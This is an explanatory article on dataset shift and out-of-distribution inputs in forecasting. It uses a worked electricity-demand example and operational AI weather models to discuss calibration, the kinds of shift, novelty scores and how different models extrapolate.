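# Dataset shift and out-of-distribution inputs: whether forecasting models signal unfamiliar data

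## What a trained model can and cannot say about its inputs

Dataset shift is a difference between the data a machine-learning model was trained on and the data it receives in use. Statisticians define it as a change in the joint distribution of inputs and outcomes, that is, in the probability of each combination of the two. As a result, a model may receive an unfamiliar input, one from a region where its training data are absent or very sparse. Much of the literature calls such an input "out-of-distribution", and also uses the term for data from a source the model was not built for, such as a broken sensor.

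A learned model returns an answer to any input of the right shape, even if the training data contained nothing like it. Whether a user can tell that an input is unfamiliar depends on what else the model, or the software around it, computes. This matters for environmental forecasting because weather centres now run learned models several times a day, while a warming climate brings conditions that are rare or absent in past records.

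### Fitting a model to the past

Take a city whose grid operator wants to predict the day's electricity demand from the day's temperature. The operator has several years of records, and every day in them was between 5 and 35 °C. Each day supplies a pair: an input x, the temperature, and an outcome y, the demand in megawatts (MW). An analyst picks a flexible formula f with adjustable constants w, usually called weights, and a computer changes the weights step by step to make the average squared miss over the n recorded days as small as it can:

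loss(w) = (1/n) Σ (yᵢ − f(xᵢ; w))²

The fitted curve will probably be U-shaped, since people heat their homes on cold days and run air conditioning on hot ones. To test the curve, the analyst leaves some recorded days out of the fitting and measures its prediction errors on those days.

Suppose these misses come to about 30 MW. The held-back days share their city, their years and their inhabitants' habits with all the others. Behind the whole record stands the training distribution, the probabilities with which the process behind the training data produces each input and outcome, and the test estimates the average squared error under that distribution:

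average error = ∫ e(x) p(x) dx

Here e(x) is the expected squared miss at temperature x, and p(x) expresses how often that temperature occurs. If days above 34 °C make up one in a thousand, the misses on them get a weight of one thousandth, and where p(x) is zero they get no weight. The analyst could replace the curve above 35 °C with a flat line, a steep climb or a drop to zero without changing the score on the held-back days. So the 30 MW is no evidence about a 42 °C day unless someone adds an assumption about the curve at that temperature, such as that air conditioning keeps adding load at a steady rate, and the record cannot confirm that assumption.

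The support of a distribution is the set of inputs it can produce, however rarely. It can be wider than the range of the records. For example, the city's climate may have been capable of producing a 37 °C day once in thirty years, even if the records don't include one. Such a day would be inside the support but still unfamiliar. The records don't show where the support ends, so practical checks compare a new input with the data.

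An ordinary model does not compare new inputs with its training data. After fitting, the forecasting program contains the formula and its weights, but not the training days. If someone enters 42 °C, the program multiplies and adds, then returns a number in the same format as the one for 20 °C. Many programs do keep the mean and standard deviation of the training inputs, because they use them to rescale each new input. With a mean of 20 and a standard deviation of 7, the value 42 becomes about 3.1, which an alert person would find suspicious, but the program puts it into the formula without checking it.

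### The same procedure for the atmosphere

An AI weather model is a neural network trained on past atmospheric states to predict the next one. A neural network is a formula built from many layers of weighted sums and simple non-linear steps. *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (Moldovan, Pinnington and colleagues, 2025) describes one such model, the AIFS, from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). Its input is the state of the global atmosphere now and six hours ago, the outcome is the state six hours from now, and the loss is again the mean squared error. For longer forecasts, the software feeds each prediction back in as the next input, so a ten-day forecast takes forty steps. A second phase of training prepares the network for this by using chains of predictions up to 72 hours long.

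The pairs for the first phase come from ERA5, a European reanalysis of global weather, for the years 1979 to 2022. Dueben, Bauer and colleagues explain in *Machine learning is revolutionizing weather forecasting* (2026) that a reanalysis uses a single stable system to combine several decades of observations with a model, giving the best available estimate of the weather everywhere. Most AI weather models train on ERA5, so their training distributions are similar, covering roughly the weather of the last four or five decades. Any one place will have had few of its rarest heatwaves in that time.

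A neural network does not by default keep its forecasts within physical limits. The earlier AIFS often predicted negative precipitation, and sometimes more rain from convection (rising warm air) than rain in total. Moldovan and colleagues added a final layer that, among other things, sets negative values to zero. This fixed the problem and improved the precipitation forecasts, but the engineers had to specify each physical limit and build it in. The layer also acts only on outputs and gives no warning when it changes one. Similarly, a rule that electricity demand cannot fall below zero would block a negative forecast at 42 °C but let a plausible wrong one through.

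Inputs can also change while the weather stays the same. The AIFS starts each forecast from an analysis, an estimate of the current atmosphere that ECMWF's physics-based system derives from observations. In 2026 ECMWF prepared a new version of that system, Cycle 50r1, which treats the ocean, snow and sea ice differently, so its analyses differ slightly. ECMWF reports that forecasts from the existing AIFS ensemble got worse when they started from trial data of the new cycle, so it had to upgrade both systems on the same day. Chantry, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *Adapting the AIFS for 50r1*, had five months of trial data for retraining. Mixing these into the older data worked better than a final round of training on the new data alone, and the retrained models beat their predecessors on the new inputs. But errors in near-surface Arctic temperature were still as much as 30% above those of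 the old model with the old analyses. The team concluded that the new version had not fully learned the temperature profile over snow-covered sea ice. Part of the 30% may come from the scoring method, since the team scored each model against its own starting analyses and found the losses less evident against observations. ECMWF discovered the problem by scoring trial forecasts, which can only be done once the outcomes are known.

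### One forecast or many

AIFS Single, the version that Moldovan and colleagues describe, is deterministic, so it produces one forecast from each starting state. Training on squared error pushes such forecasts toward the average of the possible outcomes. If demand on 30 °C days is 1,100 MW half the time and 1,300 MW the other half, the forecast with the smallest squared error is 1,200 MW, a value that never occurs. In weather forecasts, the same effect blurs fronts and storm centres, because training rewards what the Met Office's *New research shows AI can produce trustworthy, physically realistic weather forecasts* calls "a safe, averaged prediction".

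An ensemble forecast is a set of forecasts for the same moment, called members, that differ slightly from one another. Forecasters using physics-based models often create the differences by nudging the starting state. ECMWF's learned ensemble, AIFS ENS, has 51 members and reaches 15 days ahead. *AIFS-CRPS* (2024) sets out its original method, in which the network itself contains randomness and training minimises the continuous ranked probability score:

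CRPS = (average distance of members from the outcome) − ½ (average distance between members)

A lower score is better. If the outcome is 950 MW, two members at 900 and 1,000 MW are each 50 away from it. The average distance between members is also 50, counting all four pairings, including each member with itself. Half of that distance is subtracted, so the score is 50 − 25 = 25. Two members that are both at 900 score 50. Training therefore favors ensembles whose members differ about as much as the outcomes in the training data require. The AIFS used a variant that corrects for small ensembles, and its May 2026 version has a newer loss. In experimental work, NOAA, the US weather and ocean agency, instead made 31 members from network weights saved at several points during training.

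Physics-based models compute the next state from numerical forms of physical laws, such as those governing air motion and heat exchange. They also approximate some processes, such as those in clouds, but their core equations are not fitted to past weather. Climate emulators are learned models that replace all or part of a physics-based climate model in simulations of years to centuries. They take their own output as input many more times than a model making a ten-day forecast does.

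Several national and international centres had AI systems in daily operation by 2026. ECMWF runs AIFS Single and AIFS ENS, both in their second version since 12 May, beside its physics-based model. NOAA runs a single AI forecast (AIGFS), an AI ensemble (AIGEFS), and a hybrid that, according to NOAA's *NCEP AIGEFS/HGEFS Operational Verification*, pools 31 AI members with 31 physics-based ones. DWD's *Bundesverkehrsminister Patrick Schnieder startet KI-basierte Wettervorhersage des Deutschen Wetterdienstes* (2026) announced that the German weather service had put its model AICON into operation on 2 March. AICON is deterministic and was trained on the service's own analyses of 15 years of weather. This record is shorter than ERA5, so it probably contains fewer rare events, though a larger share of it comes from today's warmer climate. Environment and Climate Change Canada (2026) chose a hybrid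 in which an AI forecast gently steers the large-scale patterns of a physics-based model, while the physical equations determine how smaller features such as heavy rain develop. The British Met Office had not yet made its own AI model, FastNet, operational.

### Error, spread and calibration

Root mean square error (RMSE), the square root of the average squared error, is the usual measure of accuracy for a single forecast. Squaring gives large errors extra weight, so errors of 10 and 70 MW give an RMSE of √((100 + 4,900)/2) = 50 MW, more than their plain average of 40 MW.

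Ensemble spread measures how far apart the members of an ensemble are. The American Meteorological Society's *Ensemble spread* defines it as the average difference between the members and their mean, while many researchers use the standard deviation. Members at 950, 950, 1,050 and 1,050 MW have a mean of 1,000 MW and a spread of 50 MW by either definition. Calculating the spread doesn't require the outcome, so a forecaster can do it in advance and use the result to predict the likely size of the error.

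That use depends on calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Weather researchers also call it reliability, as in *Are we misdiagnosing ensemble forecast reliability?* (2025). If a calibrated model gives a 70% chance of demand above 1,200 MW on each of 100 days, demand should exceed that level on about 70 of them. Rodwell, Richardson and colleagues (2017) add that an ensemble can be tested by checking whether its average error equals its average spread over many forecasts, as it should if the ensemble is calibrated.

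Averaging over all forecasts can hide failures on unusual days. For example, a model might make 1,000 daily forecasts, each with an interval that should contain the outcome 90% of the time. If the intervals contain the outcome on 900 of the 990 ordinary days and on none of the 10 hottest days, overall coverage is still 90%. The model appears perfectly calibrated even though its intervals are useless in extreme heat.

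### Three things called a signal

People who ask whether a model signals unfamiliar input may be asking whether its forecast interval widens. It can, but nothing guarantees that it will. Suppose the operator's model, fitted to days between 5 and 35 °C, forecasts 900 MW for a 20 °C day, with a 90% interval from 860 to 940 MW. For a 42 °C day, it might forecast 1,600 MW, with an interval from 1,200 to 2,000 MW. The operator would see that the forecast is uncertain and would probably buy reserve power, without learning why it is uncertain. But the model could just as well forecast 1,600 MW with an interval of 40 MW either way. The interval's width is also a fitted function of temperature, and at 42 °C the records constrain it no more than they constrain the central estimate.

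A novelty score is a number computed for one input that is meant to rise as the input becomes less like the training data. In the example, the score could be the distance to the nearest recorded temperature, which is close to zero at 20 °C and 7 degrees at 42 °C. If the operator sets a threshold of 2 degrees, the hot day triggers a flag, which is an explicit warning not to trust the prediction as usual. The model's forecast of 1,600 MW still appears next to the flag. Because the flag depends only on the input, the forecast may still be accurate if demand happens to keep climbing the way the curve does.

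The software could also withhold its forecast for 42 °C, and the operator would turn to a fallback such as an engineer's estimate. This requires a rule for when to withhold, typically a limit on a novelty score or on the width of the interval. The drawback is that the operator would have no forecast from the software on what may be the most strained day of the year.

A forecast can be rightly uncertain even when the input is familiar. For example, the training records may include hundreds of days at 16 °C, with demand near 750 MW on holidays and near 950 MW on working days. A model that receives only the temperature should give a wide interval at 16 °C, and that interval can be perfectly calibrated. Flagging the input as unfamiliar would be a false alarm. Similarly, when a storm may pass either side of a city, the members of a weather ensemble can diverge even though the training data contain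 many storms of that kind.

Weather centres routinely produce spread, but not novelty scores. ECMWF's full list of output parameters for AIFS ENS v2 includes temperature, wind, wave height and snow cover, and has no measure of how familiar the starting state was. Observations can be rejected earlier in the chain, because the conventional system that prepares the analysis also performs quality control on them, as Dueben and colleagues point out. This check is meant to exclude faulty measurements, though, so a genuine temperature record should pass. ECMWF is also testing a prototype that forecasts from observations without any analysis. *From observations to forecasts* (ECMWF, 2026) lists real-time quality control and changes in the observing network among the open challenges. At the US National Hurricane Center, specialists still decide which model to trust. Its operations chief, Dan Brown,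 told AFP in The Straits Times' *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026) that individual models can "wildly flip" their predicted track or intensity from one run to the next.

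## Dataset shift and inputs from another source

Some unfamiliar inputs are just rare, like a 37 °C day in a city that gets one every thirty years. Others have a cause that may persist. The process behind the training data may have changed, as when summers grow hotter, or the input may have come from a different process, as when a broken thermometer sends an error code. The right response depends on the cause, which often can't be determined from the input alone.

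### Two ways to split the joint distribution

Let P(x, y) be the joint distribution of inputs x and outcomes y. Probability theory offers two ways of writing it as a product:

P(x, y) = P(x) P(y|x) = P(y) P(x|y)

P(x) is how often each input occurs, and P(y|x) is how likely each outcome is for a given input. Similarly, P(y) is how often each outcome occurs, and P(x|y) is how likely each input is for a given outcome. The joint distribution is the product of either pair, so if it changes, at least one factor in each pair must change too. The main kinds of shift are named after the factor that changes.

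In covariate shift, P(x) changes but P(y|x) stays the same (a covariate is an input variable). For the grid operator, hot days become more or less common, but a 30 °C day brings the same demand as before. In concept shift, P(y|x) changes, so the same temperature leads to a different demand.

Label shift, also called prior probability shift, is a change in P(y) while P(x|y) stays the same. The concept suits problems in which the outcome causes the input, such as when hail in a storm causes a strong radar echo and a model might infer the hail from the echo. Suppose 10% of storms in the training data carry hail, and 80% of hailstorms and 20% of other storms produce strong echoes. Strong echoes then occur in 0.08 + 0.18 = 26% of storms, and the chance that a storm with a strong echo carries hail is 0.08/0.26, or 31%. If hail becomes three times as common, strong echoes occur in 0.24 + 0.14 =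 38% of storms, and that chance rises to 0.24/0.38, or 63%. The model's estimate of 31% is then far too low, even though hail reflects radar waves as it did before.

If the forecasters know that this is label shift, they can work out the new hail frequency from the echoes alone, because 38% of echoes would be strong only if 30% of storms carried hail. But if they assume covariate shift, they keep the old chances of hail, 31% for a strong echo and 3% for a weak one, and conclude that 13% of storms carry hail. The echoes fit both answers equally well. Tasche (2023) makes the general point that inputs alone cannot distinguish between joint distributions with the same input distribution, so an analyst has to assume what stayed constant. Analysts can often base that assumption on what they know about causes.

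The vocabulary took about a decade to settle, to the extent that it has. *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (Shimodaira, 2000) introduced the term covariate shift for any case where the density of inputs in the observed data differs from the density on which predictions will be evaluated. The broader term dataset shift came from *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* (Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues, 2009), a collection that grew out of a 2006 workshop. *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* (Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues, 2012) compared the existing definitions and proposed formal ones. It tied covariate shift to problems in which the input causes the outcome, and label shift to problems in which the outcome causes the input. Temperature drives electricity demand, so under these definitions label shift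 does not apply to the grid operator's case.

Moreno-Torres and colleagues also restricted concept shift to cases where P(x) stays constant. They set aside shifts that change both factors because they considered them rarer and "so hard that we currently consider them impossible to solve". The claim about rarity is doubtful for electricity demand. Hotter summers lead people to buy air conditioners, so temperatures and the demand at each temperature tend to change together.

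### Inputs that another process produced

All these definitions take for granted that the inputs still come from the process the model's builders had in mind. An out-of-distribution source is some other process that supplies an input. It is possible to write this as a dataset shift too. If a fraction ε of inputs comes from a source with distribution Q, then

P_use(x) = (1 − ε) P(x) + ε Q(x)

which is just a change in the distribution of inputs. Amos Storkey, who wrote the opening chapter of the 2009 collection, has a category for roughly this, "source component shift", in which the data come from several sources and their proportions change. So the mathematics does not separate a changed process from a foreign one. The separation depends on what the model is for. The operator wants a demand forecast for a 41 °C day, and the temperature is relevant to it. An error code says nothing about the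 temperature, so no formula relating temperature to demand can make use of it.

Gawlikowski, Njieutcheu Tassi and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Uncertainty in Deep Neural Networks*, classify a prediction's uncertainty by where the input came from. In-domain uncertainty concerns inputs from the training distribution, where errors arise from flaws in the model or the difficulty of the task. Domain-shift uncertainty concerns inputs from a shifted version of that distribution, such as a blurred photograph of a dog given to a network that tells cats from dogs. Out-of-domain uncertainty arises when the same network receives a photograph of a bird. In their example from earth observation, a network separates forest from settlement in aerial pictures. Clouds over the trees are a change in the environment, while pictures of cows and pigs belong to another task.

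Gawlikowski and colleagues separate the bird photograph from a failed sensor because the photograph is a valid input for some other network. That difference matters little to someone deciding whether to trust the prediction, so both count here as out-of-distribution sources. The overlap between the categories is a bigger difficulty. The survey lists insufficient coverage by the training data as a cause of domain shift and insufficient training data as one cause of out-of-domain uncertainty, so the 41 °C day could go under either heading.

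Researchers in image recognition mostly distinguish covariate shift, in which objects of known classes look different, from semantic shift, in which objects belong to new classes. *ImageNet-OOD* (2023) expresses semantic shift as P_train(y) = 0 for every new label y. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) gives the examples of a driving system that has to work at night, which is covariate shift, and one that encounters a bicycle for the first time, which is semantic shift. According to Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, researchers usually test whether a model still gives the right answer under covariate shift, but want it to make no prediction when the class is new. A food classifier, for example, should reject a selfie instead of naming a dish.

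This division does not carry over well to forecasting. Demand in megawatts and temperature in degrees have no classes, so a new class can't appear. The nearest counterpart to a new class is an input from another source. An extreme but genuine heatwave is more like the night-time street, because the user still wants an answer. Much of the research on detecting out-of-distribution images tests methods on new classes, and success on those tests is weak evidence that the same method would detect a heatwave.

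### Five cases from one power grid

The operator's records run from 5 to 35 °C, and the flag keeps its threshold of 2 degrees. Suppose first that days above 30 °C made up 5% of the records and now make up 20% of each year, without ever exceeding 35 °C. This is covariate shift, and no single day reveals it, since the records contain plenty of days at 33 °C. It still matters for accuracy. If the model's RMSE is 28 MW on cooler days and 60 MW on hot ones, the overall figure rises:

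- in training: √(0.95 × 28² + 0.05 × 60²) ≈ 30 MW
- in use: √(0.80 × 28² + 0.20 × 60²) ≈ 37 MW

The operator can notice the change by counting hot days. One summer may not be enough evidence, because hot days come in clusters and the old climate could also produce a year with many of them. The operator also has to compare each count with the same season in earlier years, or normal summer heat will look like a shift.

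A 41 °C day is different because a single reading is enough to flag it. If the old climate could not produce such a day, the reading also proves that the distribution has changed. If the old climate could produce one with some tiny probability, the reading is only strong evidence of a change. The definition of covariate shift, which requires P(y|x) to stay the same, is hard to apply here, although the term seems natural. P(y|x) equals P(x, y)/P(x), which at 41 °C is zero divided by zero if the training distribution rules out such a day, so the training data contain no relation at that temperature that could stay the same.

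Now suppose the temperatures stay the same, but the share of the city's 500,000 homes with air conditioning rises from 20% to 50%. If each newly equipped home draws an average of 1 kW more on a 30 °C day, demand at that temperature rises by 150 MW, say from 1,200 to 1,350 MW. This is concept shift. Every temperature reading is familiar, so the distance score stays near zero. No other score computed from the temperature could detect the change either, because the distribution of temperatures is the same as before. The model will keep forecasting 1,200 MW with its usual narrow interval, and the operator will learn of the problem when forecasts for hot days repeatedly turn out too low.

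Whether a change counts as concept shift depends on which inputs the model receives. Suppose the model received the share of homes with air conditioning, a, as a second input. If the training data covered enough different values of this share, P(y|x, a) could stay constant while the share rose. The same event would then be covariate shift, and a novelty score could respond to it. Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2025), in *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data*, describe a similar problem as common in practice: models that predict electricity demand from the time, temperature and humidity fail when the climate changes or renewable energy spreads. Rooftop solar panels, for example, reduce the demand on the grid at a given temperature, and none of the three inputs records how many panels there are.

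The remaining two cases involve inputs from another source. Many instruments send −999 when they have no measurement. A simple check for physically possible temperatures catches this code. Deleting all the days with error codes before fitting the model can cause a subtler problem. Storkey points out that sensors may fail more often in the conditions that produce extreme measurements. The cleaned records would then contain too few extreme days, which statisticians call sample selection bias.

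Finally, suppose a replacement thermometer works but reports in Fahrenheit, and the software reads the numbers as Celsius. On a 20 °C day it sends 68, which raises the flag. On a day of about −1 °C it sends 30, which is an ordinary value in the records, so the distance score stays near zero and the model forecasts the demand of a hot summer day in freezing weather. A correct reading would have raised the flag, because the records have no day below 5 °C. The software could catch the error if it also checked the date or a neighbouring station, because 30 °C in January is an unfamiliar combination even though each value is familiar by itself.

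The Fahrenheit thermometer would count as what Storkey calls domain shift, a form of dataset shift in which an underlying quantity x₀ keeps its relation to the outcome but the map from x₀ to the recorded input, x = f(x₀), changes. Inflation changes this map for prices, and lighting changes it for the colours in a photograph. ECMWF's switch to Cycle 50r1 is an example from weather forecasting. The name of the shift matters less than how to correct it. Converting Fahrenheit to Celsius takes one line of arithmetic, whereas ECMWF retrained its models.

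### Reweighting, retraining, widening and rejecting

Shimodaira's remedy for covariate shift is to give each training example a weight:

w(x) = p_use(x) / p_train(x)

When hot days rise from 5% to 20% of the year, each hot day in the records gets a weight of 0.20/0.05 = 4, and each cooler day gets 0.80/0.95, or about 0.84. The fitting procedure then minimises the weighted sum of squared errors. How much the weights change the fit depends on the formula. A straight line cannot match a U-shaped relation, so the weights will pull it toward the hot days and make it fit worse elsewhere. A flexible curve that already fits well at every temperature will barely change.

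Storkey uses this point to argue that covariate shift doesn't fundamentally matter for a model that has P(y|x) right. His example is the risk of lung cancer given a person's smoking habits. A public smoking ban may change how many people smoke, but it doesn't change the risk for someone whose own habits stay the same (he leaves passive smoking aside). In his view, reweighting mainly saves computation, because it lets a simple model do well in the region that matters. Reweighting also tends to make estimates vary more from sample to sample when data are limited, as Kanamori and Shimodaira explain in a later chapter of the same collection.

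Reweighting does not help in the operator's other cases. At 41 °C the density p_train(x) is zero, so there are no examples to give more weight. After air conditioning has spread, p_use and p_train are equal, so every weight is 1. The operator then needs to retrain the model on recent days, with less weight on the old ones or none. Until there are enough recent days, adding the average recent miss of 150 MW to the forecasts for 30 °C days would remove most of the error. Both steps require outcomes from the new conditions. Storkey considers it negligent to put a model into use without checking it in its actual environment, where that is possible, and he notes that even a few outcomes give a lot of information about a shift.

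On the first 41 °C day, the operator has no record of demand at that temperature. It could use records from a hotter city, assuming that people there use electricity in much the same way. Otherwise, it is sensible to keep the forecast, flag it, and widen its interval by judgement rather than reject the input, because the temperature is real and the operator needs some estimate of demand. An error code should never reach the model. The software can replace it with a reading from another station, or use a forecast that doesn't depend on temperature.

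Misdiagnosing a shift can do harm. If the operator mistakes the large errors at readings of 30 for concept shift and retrains on the Fahrenheit data, the new model will learn that readings of 30 sometimes go with winter heating demand, and its forecasts for real 30 °C days will get worse. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) makes the related point that even images with the same type of shift can need different interventions, since removing noise may make one image usable while another can only be discarded.

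Handling a shift can also conflict with reporting it. Wang, Vaze and Han (2024) describe this for covariate shift in images, where a network that recognises a dog in any style of picture has less reason to flag an unfamiliar style. They propose a measure, Outlier-Aware Accuracy, that accounts for both goals. For the grid operator, a flag on a 38 °C day is useful if the forecast is likely to be poor, but a nuisance if the curve still holds at that temperature.

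### Familiar inputs and unprecedented outcomes

An unfamiliar input and an unprecedented outcome can each occur without the other. Suppose demand on 33 °C days averages 1,300 MW with a standard deviation of 60 MW, and the highest demand on record is 1,450 MW. If demand on such days follows a normal distribution, each day has about a 0.6% chance of breaking the record. Over forty such days, treated as independent, the chance of at least one new record is about 22%. The input on the record day would be ordinary, so a distance score would correctly be close to zero, and a calibrated model would have given the record about a 0.6% chance in advance. Conversely, a 41 °C day might be unfamiliar to the model but fall on a public holiday and bring a demand of 1,250 MW, which the grid has handled many times.

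Weather forecasts have the same structure on a larger scale. The input is the state of the whole atmosphere, while a record is a value at one place. A starting state with only common features, such as a high-pressure system, dry soil and warm air arriving from the south, may lead to a record temperature if those features coincide over one region. So a record temperature does not show that the model received an unfamiliar input. If the forecast was too cool, one possible reason is the averaging effect of squared-error training, which also occurs with familiar inputs.

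The distinction is less clear in forecasts made of many steps. In an AI weather model, the output of one step is the input to the next. A ten-day forecast may start from an ordinary state and reach an unprecedented one after twenty steps, and from then on the model's inputs are unfamiliar. A check on the starting state alone would miss this, so the software would also have to score the intermediate states. These may be unfamiliar because the weather is exceptional or because the model's own errors have accumulated.

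### Disagreement over terms

Moreno-Torres and colleagues compared definitions and found contradictory ones even for "covariate shift". In several papers, the definition required P(y|x) to stay the same, but Cieslak and Chawla wrote that covariate shift has occurred when P(y|x) differs. Another paper contained two definitions that were not equivalent. Researchers also called dataset shift by other names, such as "concept drift", "changing environments" and "fracture points", which makes the literature hard to search.

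The term "out-of-distribution" has similar problems. Tamang and colleagues apply it to any test data whose joint distribution differs from that of the training data. By that definition, a 20 °C day is out-of-distribution if it belongs to a year with more hot days than before. They also treat concept shift and semantic shift as the same thing. Yang and colleagues use the term mainly for new classes, which would exclude even the 41 °C day. *Can Your Generative Model Detect Out-of-Distribution Covariate Shift?* (2024) defines covariate shift as a change in the fine detail that accompanies a given coarse structure in an image, while the distribution of the coarse structure stays the same. This definition is workable for noisy images but doesn't apply to a single temperature reading, which has no fine detail.

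The differences sometimes go beyond terminology. At one point Wang and colleagues define semantic shift as a change in P(y|x) while P(x) stays the same, which is how Moreno-Torres and colleagues define concept shift when the input causes the outcome. If this definition is taken literally, a detector that examines only images could never find semantic shift, for the reason Tasche gives. The detectors in their paper still find new classes, because a new kind of object usually brings new kinds of images. Their later definition avoids the problem by treating an object's category and its other attributes as properties that can change separately. A claim that a method detects out-of-distribution data therefore means little unless the reader knows which data the researchers used.

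Even with an agreed definition, the boundary between in-distribution and out-of-distribution inputs would be gradual. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Long, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compares it to the puzzle of how many grains one can remove from a heap of sand before it stops being a heap. Most image benchmarks call a picture out-of-distribution if its label is absent from the training set. Oddly, this rule counts a picture labelled "African bush elephant" as out-of-distribution even when the training set has the label "African elephant", and a picture labelled "athlete" even when the athlete is wearing a T-shirt, which is a known class.

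Long and colleagues measured degrees of shift instead. They compared pictures from ImageNet-21K, a very large labelled collection, with ImageNet-1K, the smaller set on which the tested networks had trained. They computed each picture's features with CLIP, a network that represents images and text in the same numerical space, and split these into content and style parts. The distance to the nearest training picture measured semantic shift in the content part and covariate shift in the style part. Dividing each kind of shift into eight levels gave a grid of 64 groups, some too small to use.

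The team then ran eight detection methods on the groups. For six of them, the usual measure of how well a method separates new pictures from familiar ones rose by nearly 40% between the lowest and highest levels of semantic shift, but changed much less with style. On a second set of computer-generated pictures, however, several methods flagged extreme styles such as papercuts as unfamiliar, even when the content was close to the training data. The levels depend on CLIP's features, and another network might order the pictures differently.

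The operator's distance score has no natural boundary either. Days at 36, 37.5 and 41 °C are 1, 2.5 and 6 degrees beyond the records. The 2-degree threshold separates 36 from 37.5 only because the operator chose it. A lower threshold would cause more false alarms, and a higher one would leave more poor forecasts without a warning.

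## What models do outside their training range

The operator's records stop at 35 °C, so the forecast for a 41 °C day depends mostly on the type of formula the analyst chose. Suppose demand on warm days rises by about 30 MW per degree, from 900 MW at 20 °C to 1,350 MW at 35 °C, and the analyst fits four models to the records. Their forecasts, in MW, could be:

| Model | 35 °C | 41 °C | 50 °C |
|---|---|---|---|
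| Straight line, fitted to warm days | 1,350 | 1,530 | 1,800 |
| Decision tree | 1,320 | 1,320 | 1,320 |
| ReLU network | 1,350 | 1,560 | 1,875 |
| Gaussian process | 1,350 | 1,000 | 950 |

At 35 °C the forecasts are within 30 MW of each other, so a test on held-back days would show little difference between the models. At 41 °C they are up to 560 MW apart.

### How each formula continues

The straight line has the same slope at every temperature. A decision tree sorts days into groups, or leaves, using yes-or-no questions, such as whether the temperature is above 33 °C, and predicts the average recorded demand of each day's leaf. Every day above 33 °C falls into the outermost leaf, so the tree predicts 1,320 MW for all of them.

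A tree of this kind can never forecast more than the highest demand in its records. *Uncertainty-Aware Extrapolation in Bayesian Oblique Trees* (2026) demonstrates this limit with artificial data generated from y = 2x₁ + 3x₂ + x₃ plus a little noise. The training inputs lay between 0 and 1, so the outcomes lay between about 0 and 6. In the hardest test, the inputs lay between 1.3 and 2, so every outcome was about 7.8 or more, higher than the tree could predict. A variant with Gaussian processes had much smaller errors there, and its stated uncertainty rose steadily with distance from the training data. However, the true relation was linear, which is about the easiest kind to extrapolate.

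A ReLU network consists of units that compute max(0, z), where z is a weighted sum of their inputs. Each unit adds one kink, so with a single input the network's output is a chain of straight segments, the last of which continues indefinitely. With many inputs, the segments become regions, and the network is linear within each. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, trained such networks on curved functions and fitted straight lines to their predictions along rays from the origin, outside the training data. The lines explained more than 99% of the variation in every case. Such networks therefore become linear almost as soon as the data end, and the team proved a version of this for two-layer networks of infinite width.

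How a network behaves outside its training range depends partly on the type of unit it uses. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, trained networks on x² between −3 and 3. Beyond 3, a ReLU network continues roughly along the line 6x − 9, which gives 27 at x = 6 instead of 36. A network of sigmoid units, which flatten out at both ends, levelled off near 20 on one side and 23 on the other. They also tested GELU, a smooth function similar to ReLU that is common in transformers, the architecture behind large language models. A single GELU unit flattens on one side, but a network usually contains some units that flatten on the left and others that flatten on the right, so its output kept growing in both directions. At x = 200 it returned about 1,100, while the true value is 40,000.

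Layer normalisation, which rescales the numbers inside a network to a fixed mean and spread for each input, can change how the network behaves outside its training range. Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025), in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, proved that a single such layer keeps the expected output of an infinitely wide, fully trained network within a finite bound, however extreme the input. In their experiments with ordinary networks, predictions levelled off soon after the data ended if the network had the layer, and continued the local trend if it did not. An engineer who adds the layer to make training more stable may therefore unintentionally change what the network forecasts for a heatwave hotter than any in the training data.

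A Gaussian process starts from a prior, an assumption about the outcome before any data, and adjusts it near the recorded points. Suppose the analyst sets the prior to 950 MW with a standard deviation of 200 MW, and chooses a standard kernel, the function that determines how strongly demand at two temperatures is related:

correlation = exp(−(x − x′)² / (2 × 3²))

For simplicity, this calculation uses only the record of 1,350 MW at 35 °C and ignores noise. The correlation between 35 and 41 °C is exp(−2), or 0.135, so the forecast at 41 °C is 950 + 0.135 × 400, or about 1,000 MW. The standard deviation is back to 198 MW, which gives a 90% interval from about 680 to 1,330 MW. The interval at 35 °C has no width, so the wide interval at 41 °C is a clear sign of unfamiliar input. But if demand keeps rising by 30 MW per degree, it will reach 1,530 MW, far above the interval. The width at 41 °C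 comes almost entirely from the analyst's prior.

Neural networks and Gaussian processes are more closely related than the table suggests. Ziomek and colleagues build on an earlier finding that an infinitely wide trained network returns, on average, the central forecast of a Gaussian process with a particular kernel. Without layer normalisation, that kernel grows with distance, and so does the forecast. An ordinary network returns this forecast without the error bars a Gaussian process would supply.

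### Classifiers that grow more confident with distance

A classifier does state a confidence. Suppose the operator trains a network to predict whether a day will require a reserve power plant. The network computes a score for "yes" and another for "no", and a function called softmax converts the scores into probabilities. The larger probability is the model's confidence, and with two classes it depends only on the gap between the scores:

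confidence = 1 / (1 + e^(−gap))

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that a ReLU classifier's confidence in its top class tends to 1 along almost any ray. A ReLU network has a finite number of linear regions, so a ray eventually enters one that it never leaves. There, each class's score changes at a constant rate with distance. Unless the top two rates are equal, the gap between the highest score and the others grows in proportion to distance. With two classes and a gap that grows by 0.5 per unit, the gap is 1 at distance 2 and the confidence is 0.73. At distance 20 the gap is 10 and the confidence is above 0.9999, even though there is no training data near that point.

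The theorem covers networks built from linear layers, including convolutional ones, with ReLU or similar piecewise linear steps between them. It also requires that no region have identical weights for two classes, which ordinary training would hardly ever violate. The inputs must be able to grow without limit, which rules out images because their pixel values have a fixed range. Hein and colleagues tested the idea on images anyway by multiplying random noise by a growing factor until a network was 99.9% confident. The median factor was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits and between 8 and 28 for three others. After they forced the scaled pixel values back into the valid range, at least 98.7% of the images still received a confidence above 95%.

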